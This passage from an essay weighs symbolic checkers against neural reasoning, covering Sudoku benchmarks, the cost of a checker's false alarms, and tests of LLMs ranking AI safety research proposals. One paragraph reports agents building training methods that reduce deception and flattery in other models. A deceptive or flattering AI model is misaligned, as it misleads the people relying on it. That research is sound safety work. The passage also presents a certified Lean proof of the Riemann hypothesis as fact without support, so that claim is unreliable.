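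Astra achieved the 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves its hidden reasoning between calls. So a structure outside the network helped, but it provided memory rather than rules. The games also show the player what each action does, so a model can correct its mistakes as it plays. This is easier than writing a complete plan that has to work the first time.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems. These problems have answers that a program can check, so the score doesn't measure how often the model's written proofs are right. However, in July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language.

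LLMs also have trouble recognizing bad proofs. In the Putnam experiment described earlier, the better of two methods that relied on an LLM's votes still accepted 13 of 58 invalid proofs. A proof in Lean avoids this problem, which is why mathematicians could certify the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis without reading it.

### Sudoku and the case for certified answers

Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, defend symbolic checks under three conditions:

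1. The task has hard constraints that someone can specify.
2. Checking an answer costs little compared with finding one.
3. Breaking a constraint is costly.

The peanut rule meets all three conditions, because the assistant can state the rule, look up the ingredients quickly and prevent serious harm. Choosing a menu that the guests will enjoy fails the first condition. Proving that no suitable menu exists can fail the second, because the proof may take as much work as an exhaustive search.

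Most of the evidence in the paper concerns Sudoku. Neural networks were trained on puzzles with 31 to 42 digits filled in, then tested on puzzles with only 17 to 34. The accuracy of one network, SATNet, fell from 98.3% to 3.2%. AKOrN, the best of the purely neural systems, reached 89.5%, but only by generating 4,096 candidate solutions per puzzle and choosing among them by vote.

NeurASP, by contrast, uses a neural network only to read the digits from images and a logic program to solve the puzzle. Its solutions always obeyed the rules of Sudoku after training on 25 examples, while a network that had to learn the rules needed 216,000. Kong and colleagues note that this holds only for the digits as NeurASP reads them. As with an unfaithful translation, it may produce a valid grid for the wrong puzzle if it mistakes a 1 for a 7.

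SATNet, AKOrN and the other neural systems in this comparison are small, specialized networks, not LLMs. Their results show that a network can learn a shortcut that fails on harder puzzles, but a reasoning model may not do the same. The paper's only Sudoku score for a named LLM is GPT-5's 33% on a set of 100 especially creative puzzles. That figure dates from 2025 and is a poor guide to current models, given how quickly the scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose.

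The theoretical argument is also overstated. Kong and colleagues cite a proof that any neural network must produce wrong outputs on some inputs. This can't be true of every task, because a large enough network can represent any fixed yes-or-no function exactly, including whether a completed 9-by-9 grid is valid. In practice, it is hard to train a network to compute that function and then confirm that it does.

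Kong and colleagues say their position would be refuted if a purely neural system broke the constraints on fewer than 1% of the puzzles in a preregistered test. The puzzles would have to differ from those in its training, and the system could not use a solver or checker while answering or have the constraints built into its design.

Running this test on a commercial LLM would be hard, because outsiders don't know which puzzles were in its training data. The test would also need a few hundred puzzles, since a model that fails nearly 3% of the time could still get a perfect score on 100.

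The test provides evidence about whether networks need symbolic help to be accurate, but not about whether users need a way to check individual answers. It measures a success rate, while much of the paper's argument concerns single answers. Kong and colleagues write that even a system with 99.9% accuracy can't show whether a particular output is correct, and that argument would be just as strong if an LLM passed the test.

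### How much of the level has to be separate?

Kong and colleagues propose a system in which a network suggests an answer and a checker tests it. If the answer fails and a few rounds of feedback don't fix it, a solver takes over. Every output must pass through the checker or the solver.

They contrast this with an LLM that calls a solver when it chooses. Such an LLM may answer without calling the solver, translate the problem wrongly or ignore the result. Their proposal prevents the first and last of these failures but doesn't guarantee a correct translation. (They put LLM-Modulo in the same group, which seems unfair, because a plan can't leave its loop until every hard critic accepts it.)

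The network adds nothing to solving Sudoku once the puzzle is in digital form. According to the paper's figures, the network takes about 10 milliseconds to suggest a solution, while an ordinary Sudoku program solves the hardest puzzles in about 0.04 milliseconds. The design makes sense when the solver is slow or the input is a photograph or a conversation.

Assurance requires less separation than Sun proposes. An LLM can choose the method, do the reasoning and write the proof, as long as a separate program checks the result against a specification that the LLM can't change. The checker can be small, like Lean's kernel, and doesn't need its own memory, goals or general rules of thought.

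Even an imperfect checker can improve on a very accurate LLM. Suppose an LLM is right 99.9% of the time, and the system accepts 99% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. Out of 100,000 answers, the results would be:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 98,901 | 999 |
| Wrong answers | 5 | 95 |

The number of wrong answers that reach users falls from 100 to 5, but the checker raises about 10.5 false alarms for every mistake it catches. Ignoring the cost of running it, the checker is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 10.5 times as much harm as a false alarm. An allergic reaction is easily that harmful, while a slightly dry roast probably isn't. As LLMs improve, fewer checks will be worth their false alarms, and those that remain will mostly guard against serious harm.

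### Questions with no usable specification

Some important questions have no specification to check answers against; for example, nobody can write down exactly what makes a research proposal good. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether LLMs could at least match experts' preferences among proposals for AI safety research, which aims to prevent harm from AI systems.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussions, and 68% afterwards among researchers who felt strongly confident. Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the scores differed by at least two points, which raised agreement to 77% and left 92 pairs of proposals for the test.

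In August 2026 the best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts in 60% of the 92 pairs. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both among the leaders on other tests, scored near chance. In a November rerun, reported in Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (2026), two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test is too small for these differences to show which model judges proposals best.

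Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs whose proposals addressed different research questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals address the same question, models give too much weight to how well each one answers it. An expert may care more about whether the approach is likely to work.

AI does much better at research when a program can score the results. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that developed training methods to reduce ten faults in other models, such as deception and flattery. Benchmarks measured each fault, and the agents used the scores to improve their methods. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Starting the agents from the researchers' ideas didn't improve the results.

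Two other studies reached different conclusions about which part of research is harder for AI. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to choose better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write more than 90,000 research proposals using only literature available in 2025, then compared them with papers from 2026. The models identified the topics that researchers went on to study, but rarely the specific approaches. This comparison could penalize good ideas that nobody pursued, but experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to those whose ideas appeared in no human paper.

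A top level can still check parts of a proposal. It can add up the budget, confirm that the cited papers exist and reject an experiment with no comparison group. Many poor proposals would pass all three checks. The top level could also learn rules from experts' scores, as AutoPyVerifier does with labelled answers, but its rules would reflect the experts' disagreements. On TASTE, other experts match the labels only 77% of the time, even after the team removed the closest comparisons.
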